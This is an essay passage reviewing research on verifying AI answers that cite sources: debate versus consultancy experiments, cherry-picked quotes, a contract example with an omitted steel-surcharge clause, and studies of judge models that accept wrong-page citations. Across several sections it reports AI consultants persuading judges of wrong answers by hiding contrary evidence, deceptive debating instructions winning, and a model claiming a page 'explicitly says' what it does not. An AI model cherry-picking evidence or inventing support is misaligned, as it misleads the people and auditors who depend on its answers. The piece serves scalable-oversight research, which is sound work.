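Their comparison of human debate and consultancy used 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the 10-point difference is only just statistically significant. They also added consultancy partway through the study, so the conditions were not fully matched. Khan and colleagues found the same difference with more data. In the earlier study, using GPT-4 as a debater brought no benefit, probably because it quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself.

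Khan and colleagues also measured how the quotes affect accuracy, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with arguments and quotes, and most accurate with quotes alone. Without quotes, a debater can invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Quotes limit the debater to what the story contains, but the arguments around them still help a debater who is defending the wrong answer. An auditor might therefore do better to read the quotes before the answer's explanation, although the researchers did not test this with people.

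### One party that chooses every quote

A cited answer comes from one model, with no opponent to challenge it as there would be in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept such an answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The model chooses every quote, and the person sees nothing else from the source unless they open it.

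In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for two debaters together. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates. Judges in consultancies made worse decisions despite seeing more of the text, so the number of quotes in an answer should not reassure an auditor much.

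The researchers read every session in which the judge chose wrongly and noted the causes. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues did the same for their own study and found this cause in 74% of roughly 100 mistaken consultancies. The judge had accepted a wrong answer without any plausible evidence in only 14%, and most of the misled judges had seen real quotes.

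The consultants in these cases quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would disprove it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence and didn't get it, so they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. An auditor who asks a model whether a contract contains any exceptions has the same difficulty if the model says no. But a model that merely overlooked a clause may well find it when asked, whereas a dishonest consultant has a reason to keep it hidden.

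Consultancy with an assigned side is a worst case, because commercial models aren't normally told to defend a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised the use of this setup as a benchmark for this kind of work. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a more realistic version, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer.

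"On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" reports experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before judges that were mostly weaker models. In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not see the article under discussion. On those tasks, debate with assigned sides made judges more accurate than consultancy or no help did, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself.

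In open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer for 88% of the questions on these tasks. The judges usually agreed with it, and they were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. They were still more accurate overall than judges in the corresponding form of debate, because the consultant they agreed with was usually right. Having an opponent helped mainly on the 12% of questions the consultant got wrong, where judges noticed the error much more often in a debate. A single cited answer from a good model may therefore be right most of the time, but its quotes do little to help a reader notice when it is wrong.

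### Three true quotes and a missing clause

Suppose the client asks whether the supplier can raise prices in the first two years of the supply contract. The model answers that it cannot, and gives three quotes:

- Clause 8, page 31: "The prices in Schedule 2 are fixed for two years from the commencement date."
- Clause 9, page 33: "The supplier may review the prices once a year after the second anniversary."
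- Clause 12, page 40: "No price review takes effect without three months' written notice."

The answer leaves out clause 41, on page 196: "If the market price of steel rises by more than 5%, the supplier may add the increase to any price in Schedule 2 at any time." This clause lets the supplier raise prices in the first month, so the answer is false.

A string search finds all three quotes. Each is a complete sentence, so none has a condition cut off the end, and clause 8 supports the whole claim by itself. Reading the text around the quotes adds nothing, because clause 41 is more than 150 pages away. If the auditor changes "two years" to "one year" in a copy of the contract and the answer changes too, the model used clause 8. The answer passes every check because each check starts from the passages the answer cites.

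*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes this tactic in its definition of cherry-picking, which covers using quotes to support one narrative while leaving out readily available information that contradicts it. The auditor could not tell whether a dishonest consultant had chosen the three quotes on purpose or a model had missed clause 41, because both would give the same answer.

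Collecting more verdicts on the same quotes would not help much. When Khan and colleagues had a model judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. In consultancies, it fell by up to half a point. Repeated votes can correct a judge's occasional mistakes but can't add evidence the judge never saw. Pooling several people's verdicts did improve accuracy in consultancies. This may be because the researchers assigned the consultant's side separately for each person, so the pool often included judges who had heard the case for the right answer.

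### Getting someone to look for clause 41

An opponent who has read the contract and must argue that the supplier can raise prices early would have a strong reason to quote clause 41. The auditor could then read the clause in a few seconds and see that the first answer is wrong.

This may not require a full debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about the same kind of hidden stories. A version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained as a judge then answered 433 questions under four arrangements:

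| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's arguments | 68% |
| Each side's consultant in a separate session, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' arguments together, written without seeing each other's | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Seven of those points came from showing the judge a consultant's case for each side, without replies. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, which leave no room for replies, as after two-round debates.

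After being trained to win, the debaters quoted 96% more words than before. The consultants, who have no opponent and so less need of evidence, quoted 70% fewer, though this decrease is barely significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result for code and logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, another could criticise it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate, and further replies made no measurable difference. Critics improved the judging in three of five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. The judges could see the whole problem, so these results are only indirect evidence about hidden clauses.

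For the supply contract, the equivalent would be a second model call that receives the contract, the question and the first answer. The model could be told to copy every passage under which the supplier might raise a price before the second anniversary, or to reply "none found". Software can confirm that the copied passages appear in the contract. A search for text that supports the first answer, like the recovery test in the Johns Hopkins study, would only return clause 8 again.

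If a search for contrary evidence returns clause 41, the auditor can settle the question by reading one sentence, but if it returns nothing, the clause may still be there. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of wrongly judged debates partly to poor quotes from the debater who was right. Those debaters were searching short stories, and the contract is 24 times as long.

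A chunked pipeline could also find clause 41 without an opponent, since one of its calls would receive page 196 and the clause makes sense on its own. But if the question were only about "price reviews", that call might not classify a steel surcharge as one.

A model told to look for contrary passages may also return irrelevant ones. It might, for example, quote a clause on interest for late payment and present it as a price rise. The auditor should be careful about leaving another model to sort these out. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested model judges that could return a verdict of "conflicting", including for claims that are literally true but mislead by leaving out context. It reports that the judges gave this verdict too rarely.

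### Short stories and two answers

Much of the newer research on debate uses tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge, such as the mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the hidden stories in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They developed debating instructions for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters by keeping the instructions that won most often and rewriting them. As in Khan and colleagues' study, judges tended to be more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. The correlation was 0.89 in one run, but that run used only ten questions, and one of the seven groups of instructions was deliberately inept, which probably strengthened the correlation. By the end of another run, instructions based on deception had become more persuasive than those based on rational argument.

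When the text is fiction, judges have almost nothing to go on except the debaters, whereas an auditor who knows supply contracts may expect a surcharge for raw materials and search for "steel" without prompting. But prior beliefs can also mislead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, where about half the judges started with a false belief. Their experiments involved 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the researchers did not hide a source text from the judges.

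Debate raised the share of correct human judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Having an opponent argue back therefore helped outside fiction too, but accuracy stayed far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' study. The lack of verified quotes may be one reason, though the topics, the judges' beliefs and the length of the arguments also differed. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

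*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) returns to quoted sources, this time for real factual claims. A consultant has to argue that a claim is true or false, and can quote reference sources if it gives their web addresses. It is told to use the sources "strategically to support your position", which is close to an instruction to cherry-pick. A judge who can open those addresses is better off than one who sees only quotes from a hidden story, but still has to find whatever the consultant chose not to quote.

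The two-answer format also makes the opponent's job easier by defining what the opponent has to prove. The question about price rises fits this format, because if the answer is "no", the opponent can argue for "yes". But if the client asks what the supplier must do when a delivery is late, the answer might list four duties and omit a fifth, which leaves the opponent with no opposing answer to defend. The auditor could use a second model call to look for missing duties, but none of these experiments tested how well models do that.

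## People and models checking cited answers

Most readers of a cited answer have to check it alone or with a second model, without an opponent to challenge it. How well this works depends on how many citations the readers and models check and how often they notice a bad one.

### Faster checks, more accepted mistakes

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) studied how visible references affect people who check an answer. HoT stands for "Highlighted Chain of Thought", a prompting method in which a model repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then puts matching tags in its step-by-step answer. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see, for example, that a price in the third step comes from the second sentence of the question.

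The researchers chose 120 answers with highlights to arithmetic and reading questions, half correct and half incorrect. They made a second copy of each answer without the highlights, which gave 240 cases. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
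| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Incorrect answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights cut the time students took by about a quarter, but students who had them accepted 45% of the incorrect answers, compared with 28% for students without them. If the published margins are standard deviations across students, with about 31 students in each group, chance could easily explain the 6-point gain in accuracy on correct answers but probably not the 17-point loss on incorrect ones.

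Models are usually right more than half the time, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still increase the share of correct verdicts on real sets of questions. At the rates in the table, this is true when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, students with highlights would wrongly reject 14 of the correct answers instead of 19, but they would accept four or five of the ten incorrect answers instead of about three. A lawyer who rejects a correct answer about the supply contract loses a few minutes rereading the clause, while one who accepts an incorrect answer could end the contract on the wrong date.

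A highlight confirms only that a number in the answer comes from the question, though the colour may give the impression that the model also used the number correctly. The students could also see the whole question. An auditor with a 300-page contract would save far more time by following a citation instead of searching, and might be more tempted to read nothing beyond the cited passage.

### Quoting and rewording

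The time a check takes also depends on how closely the answer follows the wording of its source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 write answers in four styles, all based on the same quotes for a given question:

| Style | What the model does with the quotes | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Joins them with a few words of its own | 1.19 |
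| Paraphrased | Gives the same information in other words | 1.33 |
| Entailed | Leaves out details and draws conclusions | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | Adds information of its own | 1.75 |

One question is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four sentences about the films and their directors, and the reader has to work out the answer from them. The entailed answer begins with "No" and gives the two nationalities, Argentine and British, in one sentence with three citations. It is much more useful, but the auditor has to read all three sources to check the sentence.

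Thirty-one paid annotators rated answers to 480 questions, including web searches and requests for medical advice. They also timed how long it took to decide whether the citations supported everything in a sentence. Quoted answers were the quickest to check. Paraphrasing them without adding or removing information increased the time by over 40%. Answers that GPT-4 had written without any sources were the slowest, taking up to three times as long as the quoted ones. Software had looked for citations for these answers afterwards and attached about three to each cited sentence.

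Fluency and usefulness improved as the wording moved further from the sources. A plain list of source excerpts was the least fluent, quoted answers were considerably better, and the three reworded styles were better still. Answers with citations added afterwards were rated roughly three times as useful as the list of excerpts, but their citations fully supported only 43.4% of their sentences. For Google's Gemini, tested in August and September 2024, the figure was 15.0%. These products have changed since then, but the pattern fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people preferred answers with less accurate citations.

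Worledge and colleagues suggest answers closer to the quoted style for high-stakes questions that users check often. Their timings don't show that people check such answers more accurately, because the study measured support by the annotators' own verdicts. The results with highlights give an auditor reason to doubt that a faster check is as good as a slow one. An answer can also combine the styles, with a plain sentence for the client and the quote underneath for the auditor. The auditor still has to compare the two wordings, which probably accounts for much of the extra time.

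### Contrary evidence next to the claim

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built an interface for checking citations on top of OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from open-access papers. When a reader clicks on a cited sentence, the interface splits it into separate claims. For each claim, it counts the supporting and contradicting excerpts from all the papers cited in the answer, not only those cited in that sentence. The reader can open an excerpt in the original paper, with a short explanation beside it. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see what that paper reports.

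Fifteen postgraduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this interface and ten minutes reviewing another with ChatDOC, a program that answers questions about papers. The researchers had loaded ChatDOC with the same papers. After each task, the students rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who did not know which interface they had used gave the claims rewritten after using this interface an average of 4.00, compared with 2.87 for ChatDOC. The grades for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07.

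The students also had to say whether particular pieces of evidence had appeared in their sources. They got 51.3% right after using the new interface and 17.3% after using ChatDOC. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this test favoured their design, because they had picked the evidence from the new interface's list. The rewritten claims are a better measure of what readers understood, though they come from only fifteen people rewriting two original claims.

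Eight students wrote a revision that included both supporting and contrary evidence. Six of them did so with the new interface, and all six had opened a contradictory excerpt or filtered the list for one. One student said that with ChatDOC, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective".

The interface can only find evidence in sources that the answer cites, which leaves out most of the scientific literature. With the supply contract, the whole document is the source, so a similar search would at least cover the steel surcharge on page 196. Kambhamettu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to find and sort the excerpts, which took too long for a live system, and tracked down some of the secondary papers by hand. They describe the results as closer to an upper bound on what the design can do. They also tested all its features together, so it is unclear how much of the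 improvement came from displaying contradictions.

### Whether people open the source

The participants in these studies were told to check. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Of these, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the sources that the chatbot provided.

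These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate a habit they think they should have. The researchers also interviewed eight users, and many admitted they did not always take the time to inspect sources. One said she would click on a source, but probably not when she was in a rush, because "I would have to do extra work". Neither the survey nor the interviews recorded how often people open a source. Even when Kambhamettu and colleagues asked students to review the evidence, most of those using ChatDOC skipped the links in the answer and asked the program their questions instead.

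Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in some cases with icons for its sources. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect answers at 3.63. One of the incorrect answers gave a starting dose for labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high. The source icons made little difference. Participants could not open the sources in a screenshot, so the result shows only that people can tell very little about an answer's accuracy from its appearance.

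The interviewees preferred excerpts next to the claims because these took less effort to check, and a hurried reader will at least see them.

### How many citations to check

An auditor who opens the sources has to decide how many to read. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten models with web search to 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They had a small model, GPT-4o mini, compare each citing sentence with the page it cited. For a Claude Sonnet model, 13.1% of the citations were flawed, meaning the sentence seriously distorted the source or had no basis in it. This was the second-lowest of the ten rates, which ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%.

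The model averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one flawed citation. If every answer had 12.7 citations and each were flawed independently of the others, the share would be higher:

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 = 0.83

One possible reason for the gap between 83% and 62.9% is that flaws may cluster, for instance when a model misreads a web page and cites it three times in the same answer. The same number of flaws then affects fewer answers. If all 12.7 citations count, an answer with any flaw has 2.6 flaws on average, compared with 2.0 if flaws were independent.

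The share of answers with a flaw would also be lower if the number of citations varied between answers. If half the answers had 3 citations and half had 22, the average would be 12.5, but independent flaws would affect only 65% of answers. Nearly all the answers with 22 citations would have a flaw, while most of those with 3 would have none.

The gap may also have a simpler cause. Seo and colleagues could evaluate only about 60% of the citations they collected, mainly because they could not retrieve many of the web pages. If the average of 12.7 citations per answer includes those they could not evaluate, the 62.9% was calculated from about 7.6 citations per answer, and we would expect 66% if flaws were independent. That would explain most of the gap and leave little evidence that flaws cluster. It would also mean that 62.9% is too low, since some of the unevaluated citations are probably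 flawed.

For a single answer, the auditor can calculate how likely a partial check is to find a problem. Suppose that m of the n citations are flawed and the auditor checks k of them at random. The first citation is sound with probability (n − m)/n. If it is, n − m − 1 sound citations remain among the other n − 1, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the check finds nothing:

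P(no flaw found) = (n − m)/n × (n − m − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − m − k + 1)/(n − k + 1)

P(at least one flaw found) = 1 − P(no flaw found)

With one flawed citation, the terms cancel and the chance of finding it is k/n. For an answer with 13 citations, the chances are:

| Flawed citations | Check 3 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 38% | 77% | 12 |
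| 2 | 42% | 64% | 96% | 9 |
| 3 | 58% | 80% | 99.7% | 7 |

Checking a sample of citations works well for finding answers with many flaws but poorly for finding a single flaw. At 45 seconds per citation, checking all 13 takes just under ten minutes, so the auditor might as well check them all. If a company wants answers about 50 contracts, with 13 citations each, the same check takes over eight hours.

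A random sample with no flaws can still leave many flawed citations undetected. Suppose an auditor checks ten of 40 citations at random and all ten are sound. If nine of the 40 were flawed, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the sample does not rule out a flaw rate above 20%. If the client will act on one claim, such as the date on which a contract can end, the auditor should check that claim whatever the sample shows.

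The table assumes that the auditor recognises every flaw they see. If they recognise only a share d of flaws, the chance of finding a single flaw falls to d × k/n. The students with highlights rejected 55% of the incorrect answers. An auditor who recognised flawed citations at that rate and checked all 13 citations would have a 55% chance of finding a single flaw, about the same as one who recognised every flaw but checked only seven.

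### The right case and the wrong page

A model can check every citation in all 50 answers, so there is no need to sample. The result then depends mainly on how many flaws the model finds and how many sound citations it rejects. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured both using citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, which are lawyers' written arguments. These citations name an earlier case and often the page that supports the point.

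Verma left the legal text as it was and changed the citations in three ways. Some pointed to an unrelated case. Others pointed to a different case that the same document cites elsewhere, which was possible only for the court opinions. The hardest ones pointed to another page of the correct case. The model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the source supported the point.

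| Model | Unrelated case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Sound citations rejected (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Sound citations rejected (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

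All the models noticed nearly every citation to an unrelated case. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 missed almost two-thirds of the wrong page numbers, but it raised the fewest false alarms. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong page numbers than GPT-5 did, though newer models may still do better. The results for briefs are less certain because the briefs contained only 145 citations to a specific page.

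Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because a different page of the same case can happen to support the same point. Three legal analysts labelled samples of 23 citations from each set without seeing the intended labels, and their labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the intended labels may therefore be wrong, but not enough of them to explain why the models missed about half the wrong pages.

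Verma also does not claim that changed page numbers resemble the mistakes a model makes when drafting legal text. A model might cite a page that comes much closer to supporting the point, and that mistake could be even harder to catch.

### The right topic and the wrong point

In one example, a court quotes an earlier case for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". The principle is on page 364 of the earlier case, which concerned securities for a casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and explained that the page "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in its context, but page 371 contains no such sentence.

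Verma found that in about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, the model claimed in its explanation that the page expressly stated something it did not. He attributes many of the misses to topical matching, in which a model accepts a source because it is about the right subject, without checking that it establishes the particular point. The detection rates fit this explanation, because GPT-5 accepted false sources more often when they had more in common with the right one. On court opinions, it caught 99.6% of the unrelated cases, 87.5% of the cases that the same document cited elsewhere and 55.5% of the wrong pages.

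Suppose an answer claims that the supplier may end the contract on 60 days' notice, but cites a clause that lets the supplier change its delivery schedule on 60 days' notice. A judge that checks only whether the clause is about the supplier's right to give 60 days' notice will accept the citation. To reject it, the judge has to check what the supplier may do after giving notice. Looking for a contradiction won't reveal the mistake, because the clause doesn't contradict the claim.

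The model that wrote the answer can have the same weakness. In van Dort and Heuss's experiment, matching names strongly influenced whether a model added a citation. If the first model cites a clause because it has the same subject as the claim, a second model may accept the citation for the same reason.

In the clinical study, the model judge's labels matched human labels on about nine in ten claims, but it checked the claims against short quotes. A whole page contains much more related text that a model could wrongly count as support.

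### Telling the model to look for the words

Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. Verma therefore wrote a stricter prompt. Under it, the model must check that any quoted words appear in the text it received, and reject the citation if they don't. It must also judge the specific page rather than the case in general, and may claim that a page "expressly states" something only if the page contains the words or a close paraphrase. The prompt also includes an example of a related but wrong page.

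| Model | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Sound citations rejected (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Sound citations rejected (briefs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 77.0% → 91.0% | 14.4% → 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5% → 66.3% | 15.6% → 22.6% | 64.0% → 91.0% | 14.6% → 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |

The instruction to look for quoted words accounts for only part of this gain, because GPT-5's detection rate rose by 10.5 points even on examples without quotations, compared with 14.1 points on examples with them. Verma changed several instructions at once, so the test cannot separate their effects further.

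He concludes that the prompt makes models more sceptical of all citations without making them more selective. That seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which, with the prompt, caught 15 more wrong pages in every hundred on court opinions and rejected only one more sound citation in every hundred. For the two GPT models, false alarm rates rose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Suppose an auditor has 100 citations, ten of which point to the wrong page. At the rates for court opinions with the stricter prompt, GPT-5 would flag about 22 citations, seven of them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about ten, five of them correctly. An auditor who read 22 citations at random would find only about two of the wrong pages, so checking the citations flagged by either model finds many more errors for the same amount of reading. But GPT-5 would still miss about three of the ten errors, and Claude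 Opus 4.6 about five.

### Software, models and people

Software is best for checks that don't require judging meaning, such as whether each claim has a citation, whether the cited clause exists and whether the quoted words appear on the cited page. GPT-5 missed some wrong-page citations that included quotations, and a text search would have flagged 92% of them. But the search has to allow for legal conventions, such as putting a changed first letter in brackets ("[C]reditors").

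A model is useful for a first pass over all the citations because it catches nearly every source on an unrelated subject and some of the closer mistakes. The auditor can limit topical matching by asking the model to copy out the words that establish each point of a claim, as well as give a verdict. Software can then search the page for those words. GPT-5's invented sentence about context would fail that search. The auditor would still need to read any real passage the model copied, since it could be on the right subject without establishing the point. Verma did not test this procedure, but the recovery test in the clinical study worked in a similar way.

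The search for contrary passages also suits a model, because it would take a person hours.

A person should make the final judgement on claims that someone will act on, and on close differences in meaning, such as between "may" and "must". As with quotes in a debate, reading the cited passage before the model's explanation is probably safer, especially when the explanation includes the claim that the page "expressly states" the point. The auditor should also check a few randomly chosen citations that the model did not flag. If several are wrong, the model is missing too many errors, and the auditor needs to check the rest by hand.
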